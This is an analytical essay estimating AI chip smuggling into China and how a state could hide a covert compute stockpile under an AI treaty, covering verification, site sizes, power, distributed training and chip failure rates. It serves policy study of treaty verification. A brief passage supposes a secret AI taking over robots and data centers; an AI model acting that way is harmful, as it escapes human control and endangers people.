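Confusing chip counts with H100 equivalents (H100e) can cause larger errors. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips, but it is also almost exactly ChinaTalk's total in H100e. Assuming Epoch AI's mix of chip models, 450,000 chips would equal roughly 640,000 H100e.

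### What forecasters expected in 2023

Three years ago, researchers in this field expected far less smuggling. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) thought only hundreds of controlled chips would be smuggled into China that year. They forecast that a concerted effort would bring in 5,500 chips in 2025 if there were no new countermeasures, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They gave about a 20% chance of more than 25,000.

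Buyers did make a concerted effort. The trade that the Financial Times described in spring and summer 2025 comes to a minimum of about 24,000 chips, more than four times the central forecast for the whole year. Later median estimates for 2025, of 216,000 and 280,000 chips, are above the top of the forecast's 95% interval. Those medians are weaker evidence because they are themselves modelled, but even the newspaper's minimum shows that the central forecast was much too low.

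Grunewald and Aird say they lowered their estimate partly because of a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it seems to outsiders. They were right, though, about the relative size of the methods. In their scenarios for 2025, smugglers brought in 14,000 chips using cloud companies as fronts, compared with 1,500 using many small shell companies.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published three weeks later, projected that thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year could be smuggled if smugglers tried. Grunewald and Fist recall that at the time they gave even odds that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in 2024. They now estimate that the number for that year was eleven times as high.

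### How much independent evidence there is

Several estimates put the number of smuggled chips at a few hundred thousand, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Grunewald and Fist relied on a handful of investigations by the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and others. ChinaTalk started from their result, and Epoch AI reused their ranges for dealers. The researchers also know one another's work well, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and the person who made ChinaTalk's estimate for feedback. If dealers exaggerated to reporters in 2024, all three estimates include that exaggeration.

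Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies nearly 100,000 chips across all the listings. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several sellers could be advertising the same machines.

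Epoch AI averages its estimates from cases and from markets instead of adding them, so chips counted in both do not inflate the total. For example, some of the Super Micro servers in the indictment may well be the ones that Financial Times reporters found on sale in China. Chips could also be counted twice within the list of cases if a broker bought from one of the larger operations, but the three sizeable brokers account for only about 9,200 chips, or 3% of the list's capacity.

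The estimate depends more on which unproven allegations are counted. At a 25% detection rate, the simplified calculation gives 434,000 H100e if Megaspeed is excluded and 790,000 if all of its missing chips are included. Excluding both Megaspeed and Super Micro gives less than 100,000, though Sun's guilty plea makes that scenario unlikely.

Trade statistics offer a check that does not depend on dealers or reporters. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has a strong reason to mislabel a server leaving Malaysia but much less reason to do so on arrival in China, where selling it is legal.

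At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, or fewer if importers declared the higher Chinese resale price. Lawful trade can also produce such gaps, as when Malaysia records a server as going to Hong Kong and China records it as coming from Malaysia. The difference is still good evidence that smuggling through Malaysia reached the low hundreds of thousands of H100e. That estimate excludes machines that took another route or entered China under a false description, and it fits the middle of Epoch AI's interval better than either end.

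ChinaTalk also used demand to estimate how many chips China has. One analyst added up all the chips China could get, including those rented abroad, and reached 2.8 million H100e. Another estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and reached the same number. The match gives only limited support to the total, because the demand estimate depends heavily on an assumption about usage. The minimum from demand was about 558,000, which ChinaTalk scaled up to 2.8 million by assuming that Chinese companies use 20% of their whole fleet at any time. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million. The total is also too broad to show whether 300,000 or 600,000 of the chips were smuggled.

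### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia disputes that smuggling is happening on a large scale. Jensen Huang's earlier denials are hard to maintain after Sun's plea and the rack in Shanghai, but the company's claim to have found Megaspeed's missing hardware is a more specific objection. Accepting that claim in full would lower the simplified total to 434,000 H100e, which is still very large.

Nvidia also argues that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit" (quoted in Grunewald and Fist). Even if the company sincerely dislikes smuggling, it may not know how much of it there is.

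Nvidia's point about withholding support is stronger. ChinaTalk accepts that it is unclear how much of the smuggled capacity works in large clusters, or how easily other engineers can repair it. So 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips may do less useful work than the same number in an American data center, but this doesn't change the estimate of how many arrived.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that senators pressed Huang on the smuggling numbers at the December 2026 hearing and discusses what his testimony left unanswered.

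### Do the controls still work?

Whether the controls have failed depends on what they were for. In 2023 CNAS suggested that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI developer needs. By that standard the controls have failed, because smuggling has been about a thousand times too high. Grunewald and Fist conclude that smuggling probably undermines the controls significantly. They estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the capacity for training models that China acquired in 2024. They put the share of capacity for running models lower, at 6%, because the H20, which was legal to export, is unusually good at that work.

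The controls look much more successful if the aim is only to keep China well behind the United States in total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI capacity at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips raises it to around 8%. The smuggled chips are also scattered, since many dealers sold a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. A thousand buyers with small clusters can't train the models that xAI could with similar total capacity at a few sites.

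Prices also suggest that smugglers cannot bring in as many chips as Chinese companies want. If they could, competition would push the mark-up down to the cost of moving the chips. On Epoch AI's list, Mike's chips sold for about 28% more than the manufacturer's price, and another broker's for about double. But Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips were not much more expensive than those bought legally in the United States, and that buyers waited weeks for them rather than months. Buyers who had money and needed only a modest number of chips may have found smuggled ones fairly easy to get that year.

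Grunewald and Fist want much stronger enforcement, but they think the controls still constrain Chinese companies significantly. They cite DeepSeek's founder, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". They blame smuggling largely on weak enforcement. BIS had $55 million to enforce export controls in 2024, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals. If they are right, the scale of past smuggling is evidence of BIS's limited budget as much as of whether controls can work.

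Smuggling seems to seriously weaken export controls, though the controls still have a large effect. Renting chips abroad probably weakens them more. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use just over a million H100e in data centers abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips, so stopping all smuggling without restricting rental would leave the larger source in place. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's computing power.

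### After 2025

These estimates stop at the end of 2025, and smuggling may have risen or fallen since. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling from 2024 to 2025 to the H20 ban, which left Chinese companies short of legal chips. It noted in April 2026 that Washington had since loosened the rules on paper, and that the loss of several big smuggling operations might reduce the flow. But Beijing then kept out most of the licensed H200s, so the looser rules did little to ease the shortage in mainland China.

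The number of smuggled chips could fall without reducing the computing capacity smuggled. In 2025 the average smuggled chip counted as about 1.7 H100e. If smugglers carried only B200s, they could match the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for that year with 192,000 chips, almost a third fewer. Epoch AI also finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at the same pace, the 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 would be little more than 1% of it a year later.

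Direct evidence about smuggling in 2026 is scarce and will probably remain so for a while. If cases keep taking about two years to reach court, many of the 2026 shipments that prosecutors find will not come up in court until 2028.

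## How large a secret stockpile a state could build

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, but this is a poor guide to how much China could hide under an agreement to limit AI. The smugglers hid those chips from the US government but mostly didn't need to hide them from the Chinese government. Many of the chips probably run in ordinary commercial data centers, which China would have to declare. To build a secret stockpile, a state has to leave chips off its declaration and keep foreign inspectors and spies from finding them for years.

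Smuggled chips would suit a secret stockpile because American suppliers don't know where they are and the US government doesn't know how many there are. Suppose China had 900,000 H100 equivalents in smuggled chips and declared 400,000. Both numbers are within Epoch AI's 90% interval, so the declaration would look believable despite leaving out 500,000 H100 equivalents.

### The Plan A estimate

The most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down, with supplements on the modelling. In the story, both countries put nearly all their AI chips in data centers that the other can monitor. The project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between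 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

In a reply to a critic, the AI Futures Project put the scenario's world total at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the total at the end of 2025. With that total, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The project's median is 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the world total. If the median refers to a deal that starts a year later, when the world total would be closer to 400 million, the share falls to a little under 0.4%, which is still inside the interval.

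The median estimate of 1.5 million H100e is the amount China could obtain at the outset, without subtracting the chips American intelligence might later find, which could be some or all of them. In the branch of the story that follows a covert Chinese project, that project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. This figure is one plausible case within the range rather than a separate estimate.

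China would have to hide a large part of its stock to reach the higher numbers. Chinese companies held around 8% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If that share were the same in 2029, China would have 16 million H100e. It would need to hide about one in eleven of these to reach the median of 1.5 million, and more than one in six to reach 2.8 million. American companies own far more chips, so the United States could hide 1.5 million by leaving a much smaller fraction off its declaration.

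### Can investigators find 98.5% of the chips?

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains the reasoning. Most AI chips are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that these methods should locate about 98.5% of existing chips even if China cheats as much as it can. The other 1.5% would be three million H100e in 2029, slightly above the top of the project's interval.

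The claim about giant data centers is probably true of most chips, but outsiders have confirmed it for only a small share of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI has used public sources to locate sites with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. (That total is probably in H100e, since it is close to the world capacity implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study.) The 15% is far below 98.5%, but it is a minimum, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, and intelligence agencies have better satellites and can intercept communications.

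Officials can also be unaware of a very large project. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of plans to install 115,000 Nvidia chips in Xinjiang, western China. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who had worked on or knew about American investigations of chip smuggling, and none of them had heard of the project. They also doubted that any smuggling network could deliver 100,000 advanced chips to one place. They may have been right, since the companies had only announced plans, and Nvidia pointed out that a web page is not a working data center. But nobody had tried very hard to hide the plans, and journalists still found them before these people did.

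Investigators would find more chips through sales records than with satellites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, more than three times the top of the Plan A interval. The million is only a rough ceiling, based on public information, on how many chips someone could be hiding today. Governments with access to Nvidia's books would be able to account for more chips, though Nvidia's count of its partners' sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 chips too low.

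The records are weakest for chips that China makes itself. If factories hid 5% of Huawei's expected output, they would add only around 50,000 H100e to a secret stock in 2028, but on optimistic assumptions they could add more than ten times that in 2030. Domestic chips would therefore be a larger problem for an agreement that started in 2031 than for one that started in 2028.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan's coverage of roughly 99% of the world's AI capacity depends on declarations that each side has to trust. He also notes that, by the project's own account, many of the systems needed to verify the deal do not exist yet. I think he is only partly right about the declarations. The American side could compare a Chinese declaration with Nvidia's sales, but it would have nothing similar for Ascend chips.

 

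### Does hiding more chips raise the risk of exposure?

A larger stockpile needs more sites, more electricity and more people who know about it, and each gives foreign intelligence another chance to find it. Suppose foreign intelligence has a 5% chance each year of finding any given 100,000 H100e, and that each find is independent of the others. A state with only 100,000 would have a 60% chance of keeping them secret for ten years. With 500,000, the chance of keeping all of them secret falls to about 8%, and with 1.5 million it is less than one in a thousand. The 5% is invented, and a careful state would try to prevent one discovery from leading to the next, but a larger stockpile would almost certainly still be harder to hide.

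It is less clear what would happen after a partial discovery. The Plan A interval counts chips that China could acquire without giving "unambiguous evidence" of cheating, and a government can have strong suspicions long before it has such evidence. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar shows clearly that missiles are in the air. AI has no equivalent signal. The essay also criticizes Plan A for having no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of each side wrecking the other's data centers. Beijing would know that a president with only a suspicious electricity bill and one informant would probably hesitate to do that.

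Enforcement of the export controls has been slow even when officials had good reason for suspicion. Megaspeed was still importing advanced chips in late 2025, although the US Commerce Department had been investigating it since 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and expects governments to act much faster under an agreement to do so. It argues that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop a cheating state, including destroying its AI infrastructure. That could be true of leaders who held this belief, but those who signed mainly to keep a rival from getting ahead might tolerate more doubt about whether others were cheating.

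A state could also prepare for longer than the one year in the estimate, but each earlier year would add fewer chips. In the scenario, the world's stock of chips roughly doubles every year, so about half of all the chips in existence when the deal starts would have been made in the previous twelve months. If a state diverted a constant share of new chips, starting two years ahead would give it one and a half times as many as starting one year ahead, and starting even earlier could not give it much more than twice as many. The extra time would be more useful for digging out sites, arranging power and falsifying records at domestic factories.

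The estimate's assumption of competent American enforcement matters more. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought about 3% of the world's capacity into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the Plan A range. They took several years, faced a small enforcement agency with almost no access to China, and didn't have to hide the chips once they arrived. A state would have far more money and authority, but it would face inspectors and have to keep its secret indefinitely. If it still managed to hide 3% in 2029, it would have six million H100e. If there is any doubt about how competently the United States would enforce the rules, the smuggling record makes it reasonable to give more weight to the upper end of the Plan A range and to numbers above it.

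MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would go undetected, though it says nobody knows. That is far fewer chips than in the Plan A range, but MIRI wants an agreement soon, while the world total is smaller. As a share of 20.2 million H100e, its guess is 0.05% to 2.5%, a wider range than Plan A's, with a higher upper end. MIRI also expects the hidden stock to shrink over time as chips fail and investigators find more of them.

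Locating most of the chips would thus be easier than proving that no secret project exists. Scher and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think governments could verifiably gather most AI chips into monitored sites, but they say it would be a significant challenge to be confident that a country has no secret project with undeclared chips.

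### Power and money

A running stockpile needs a lot of electricity, and the amount depends on the machines. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The Nvidia rack costs about $2.6 million. The Huawei system costs about $8 million and draws nearly 600 kilowatts, four times as much as the Nvidia rack. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e and a Huawei 910C as 0.77, the Nvidia rack provides 180 H100e and the Huawei system 296. At those rates, the Nvidia rack costs $14,400 and draws 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, while the Huawei system costs $27,000 and draws two kilowatts.

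Smuggled H100s are a third possibility. CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order in which servers with these chips cost $50,000 per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts of power, or 1.2 kilowatts each.

| Hidden stock | Nvidia GB200 racks | Smuggled H100 servers | Huawei CloudMatrix systems |
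|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 83 MW, $1.4bn | 120 MW, $5bn | 200 MW, $2.7bn |
| 500,000 H100e | 420 MW, $7.2bn | 600 MW, $25bn | 1,000 MW, $14bn |
| 1.5 million H100e | 1,250 MW, $22bn | 1,800 MW, $75bn | 3,000 MW, $41bn |

These estimates leave out buildings, staff and the links between sites, and cooling could add a fifth or more to the power. But they also assume machines that will be old by 2029. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar, so a state that could get them would need less power and money.

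Money would probably not stop a large state. China could afford even the most expensive entry in the table over several years, and a state that took chips from its own companies or factories would pay much less than smugglers charge. Electricity is cheap by comparison. At eight cents a kilowatt-hour, 1,250 megawatts running all year would cost just under $900 million.

Supplying that much power without attracting attention would be harder. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, so 1.5 million H100e of Huawei's current machines would need the output of three. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly arrange hundreds of megawatts for computing spread over many sites, though not easily. That would power 100,000 H100e of any of these machines, or 500,000 of Nvidia's. The Plan A median would need 1,000 megawatts or more unless the chips were considerably more efficient.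 In the scenario, the covert project sits under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply it without drawing on the public grid.

A state could also keep an undeclared cluster in a hidden room of a declared data center, a possibility that Baker and colleagues (2025) raise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The site would already have power, cooling and a reason for using both. If the site drew 1,000 megawatts and its operator could disguise 5% of that, the hidden room could run about 60,000 H100e of GB200s. However, inspectors would be visiting the same building, so the state would be taking a considerable risk. Underwater sites are less practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that they would be so expensive and hard to maintain that they make sense only for an operator whose main aim is concealment.

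### Chips in storage

Chips in boxes need no electricity or cooling, and only a few guards have to know where they are. The Plan A median would fill about 8,300 GB200 racks. At two square metres per rack, they would fit in one large warehouse of about 17,000 square metres, which would look like any other warehouse from above.

But the chips do no computing while they are in storage. To use them for a secret AI project, a state would need all the power listed in the table. It would also need months to install them, unless it had prepared the sites in advance. Meanwhile, the chips would be falling behind newer ones.

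Storage makes more sense for a state that expects the agreement to collapse. Normally, hidden chips would add little after a collapse, because the state could also seize its declared ones. If China had 16 million H100e in total, 1.5 million in a warehouse would be less than a tenth of what it could use. But Plan A deliberately leaves each side able to destroy the other's declared chips if the deal breaks down, which is meant to deter cheating. This would make a hidden reserve more valuable, because it might be most of what a country had left after such an exchange.

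### One large site or thousands of small ones

Developers prefer to train a model at one site, where the links between chips are short and fast. One site also needs fewer staff and only one cover story, but it is easier to see from space than several smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about ten megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data center of that capacity needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building.

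Below that size, data centers quickly become harder to identify. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100e fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data center above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the result matches what they expect from the equipment. They also warn that a state actively trying to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e might succeed, though the larger site would be difficult to hide.

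The natural compromise is a site just under ten megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide individual clusters of 5,000 chips. At 5,000 H100s per site, a stock of 100,000 would need 20 sites, 500,000 would need 100, and 1.5 million would need 300. With GB200s, a site under ten megawatts could hold the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s, so a stock equivalent to 1.5 million H100s would need only 125 sites. As chips become more efficient, each inconspicuous building can hold more computing power. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers.

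A cheat could go much further and use sites so small that none of them had to be registered. MIRI's draft treaty originally required registration for any cluster above 16 H100e. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how someone could exploit this limit through distributed training. Each site works on a different part of the training data, calculates how the model should change, and sends the result to the others over the internet. Internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center, so the sites have to exchange results less often or wait longer, which wastes some of their computing power.

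If inspectors found one of these sites, its owner could claim it was legal. To make this evasion harder, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. A site could then hold only nine H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. In the simulation, the change nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier model and required five times as many sites.

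The main weakness of this method is the number of sites it needs. At 16 H100e per site, 100,000 H100e would need 6,250 sites and 1.5 million would need nearly 94,000. MIRI expects a serious operation to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians for setup and repairs, and thinks someone would be bound to talk. That argument is persuasive for a private group. A state could make the technicians' work secret by law and put the equipment in army bases or telephone exchanges, but it would still have to trust thousands of people. It would probably do better with a hundred well-guarded sites of 5,000 chips each, although inspectors who got inside any one of them would find clear evidence of cheating.

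### What a hidden stock could achieve

Even the smallest stock in the table could be used to exceed the training limits in the proposed agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a set number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the two most lenient. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100e would pass the strictest limit in about five hours and the most lenient in six and a half months. A stock of 500,000 would pass the most lenient limit in 39 days.

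Breaking a limit is much easier than building a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow because computing power is a key driver of AI progress and the project would have far less of it than an ordinary developer. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research before the deal, 200 times as many as the covert project has. A critic asked why the project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. If progress depended only on computing power and was directly proportional to it, the project would need 200 years. In practice, adding more chips brings diminishing returns. If the speed of progress grew with the square root of computing power, the project would need about 14 years. The square-root rule is only an illustration, but its result is close to the estimate the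 critic questioned.

Under the same rule, 1.5 million H100e would take about eight years, and three million would take about six. A larger stock therefore considerably shortens the time an agreement could safely last. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the project's own model, even the 1.5% stock would take more than a decade.

A reply on behalf of the project, posted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the plan's critics, puts the chance that a covert effort would build AI matching top human experts before 2040, undetected, at about 10%. The effort would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to get help from the expert-level AI systems that everyone else could lawfully use, because monitors would check requests to them. The reply puts the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken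 by then at around 50%. On these numbers, a state would have much more reason to prepare for the end of the agreement than to hope for a breakthrough in its secret project.

Better algorithms could let a secret stockpile do more. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, 500,000 H100e could do what previously took five million. A hundredfold improvement would make them equivalent to 50 million, half of all the capacity that was doing AI research before the deal. Plan A makes this more likely in one respect, because it requires companies to publish research that a covert project could read. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk and tries to limit it by having lawful developers improve their models mainly by using more chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

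Several readers doubt that this is enough. One, commenting in the AI Futures Project's discussion of its plan, argues that researchers will probably discover and publish a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such an agreement becomes impossible once a university department's equipment can train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Some evidence also suggests that a small stock of chips is enough for much of the research. MIRI cites an early study that found about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations had needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

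However, an idea that works on a few chips may not work in a very large model, and a covert effort would have to test that with its own limited stock. The project's defenders add that people have long tried to find radically more efficient designs, such as ones modelled on the brain, without success. That is reasonable evidence about the past but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when AI systems will be doing much of the searching unless the agreement prevents this.

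The value of a hidden stock also depends on how much computing power everyone else has. The AI Futures Project thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A, in which lawful computing power keeps growing, but might give it a real advantage if the world had dismantled its chip factories and data centers. A critic in the same discussion argues that a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over robots and data centers that already existed. In a world with little computing power and few robots, the critic says, even a very capable secret AI would need years of visible construction before it could build an army, and other countries could bomb the factories.

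## How long hidden chips stay useful

A state that hides chips in 2029 may not need them until 2034 or later. By then some will have broken, and the state may struggle to get parts or software fixes for the others. The chips that still work will also matter less if everyone else has bought newer ones. Physical losses are probably between 0.5% and 9% a year, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every year or faster. A stockpile therefore loses importance mostly because others keep adding chips, and an agreement that stopped them from doing so would do a lot to preserve the stockpile's importance.

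### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known failure record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on a 504-chip cluster, reports that Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day.

That rate is a poor guide to how long a chip lasts. The chips in a large training run exchange results at every step, so one fault anywhere, even in a cable or a program, can stop all of them. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets AI chips communicate, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips whose network links each last five years on average, the first failure would come within half an hour (43,800 hours divided by 100,000 links is about 26 minutes).

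Hardware is often usable again immediately after a failure. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips. The remaining failures needed a reset, a repair or a replacement, and a reset doesn't reduce the number of working chips.

The yearly loss rate is the number of chips that died divided by the number of chip-years (the number of chips multiplied by the years they ran). The Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions over at most 2,424 chip-years, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips. An AFP story on SpaceDaily attributes an annual failure rate of 9% to Meta's Llama study, which fits if about half of the interruptions came from the chips and their memory. That figure probably overstates how many chips died, because it counts a chip as lost even if it worked again after a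 reset.

Meta has published a newer log. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The paper lists 678 interruptions by cause, and the table below groups those causes more broadly.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
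| The chip's computing circuits, on-chip memory or heat sensors | 59 | 8.7% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Storage drives, network, ordinary memory, cooling | 70 | 10.3% |
| Wrong results in calculations | 37 | 5.5% |
| Timeouts, system faults, reboots, maintenance, software bugs | 228 | 33.6% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |

The chips and their memory caused 214 of these interruptions, or 32%. With eight chips to a server, that is about 3.3 a year for every 100 chips. But Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, which is nearly three times as many per chip. With the same mix of causes, the chips and their memory would cause about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. Larger networks may have more faults. Both rates measure interruptions rather than dead chips, and a few bad servers can cause many interruptions.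 For example, the 37 cases of wrong results came from only seven servers.

Replacement records show much lower loss rates. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100s had 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four chips, all of which had failed to start up. Its 608 H100s had 1,821 errors in 146 days, and the operators replaced two. The annual replacement rates were about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s.

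Two failures are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the true failure rate for the H100s could plausibly be as high as 3%. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, so they were used less heavily than Meta's. For heavy use with good maintenance, 3% looks like a reasonable guess and 9% a pessimistic one.

Memory seems to be the H100's weak point. Each chip has 512 spare rows of memory, and when a row goes bad, the chip substitutes a spare at the next reset. The H100s in Delta have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s have 40, but the H100s have no more spare rows than the A100s. Eight of these substitutions failed on the H100s in five months, compared with none on the A100s in two and a half years. The operators replaced two H100s, and both had memory faults.

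### What would be left of 500,000 chips

If every chip has the same chance of failing each year, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N(0) · e^(−λt)

where N(0) is the number at the start, e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) is the yearly loss rate. For 500,000 chips, one of the stock sizes used earlier, the formula gives these numbers if nobody repairs or replaces anything:

| Yearly loss | After five years | After ten years |
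|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (Delta's H100s) | 480,000 | 462,000 |
| 3% | 430,000 | 370,000 |
| 9% | 319,000 | 203,000 |

Half the chips would be gone in 23 years at a loss rate of 3% a year, and in just under eight years at 9%. A secret project that ran for ten years would lose less computing than the last column suggests, because most of the chips would be working for most of that time. Its total computing over the decade would be about 14% lower than if no chip had failed at a 3% loss rate, and about a third lower at 9%.

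The formula assumes that a chip's age makes no difference, which is wrong for both new and old chips. New clusters are often unreliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly deployed accelerators in which the share available for work rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as engineers got better at finding and isolating faults. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), engineers at another cluster cut its daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Some of this improvement came from people learning to run the machines rather than from fewer chips failing. But a state that kept its servers in boxes would face these early problems only when it switched them on, possibly in a hurry and with no supplier to call.

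Chips may also fail faster as they age, but there is little evidence yet about when this starts. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so none has run for five years. If the stock lost 3% a year for five years and then 15% a year for another five, about 203,000 chips would remain, the same as with a steady 9%. A study that stopped after three years would record only the 3% rate and miss the later increase.

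Chips in storage should last longer than chips in use. Heat, electric current and repeated warming and cooling cause much of the wear in electronics, and all three largely stop when the power is off. Damp can still corrode contacts, and batteries and cooling parts deteriorate even in storage. The field studies cover only chips in use, so any loss rate for storage is a guess. If it is 0.5% a year, 311,000 of the 500,000 chips would still work after five years in storage and five years of hard use with 9% lost each year, compared with 203,000 after ten years of hard use.

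### Repairs, parts and support

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It can't legally do that for restricted chips in China, and a local repair trade has developed instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small firms offering repairs. One in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 chips a month, charging $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. Their work includes repairing fans, circuit boards and memory faults.

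A stock of 500,000 chips with a 9% loss rate would need 45,000 repairs in its first year, and those two firms together could do 8,400. At $2,000 each, the repairs would cost $90 million. A state could easily afford that, so a shortage of skilled technicians would probably limit repairs more than money would. The workload could also be much heavier, since industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies 100,000 to 250,000 repairs a year. That is far above what the field studies suggest, perhaps because a broken fan counts as a repair, many of China's restricted chips have run around the clock for years, and repairers mainly see the chips that break.

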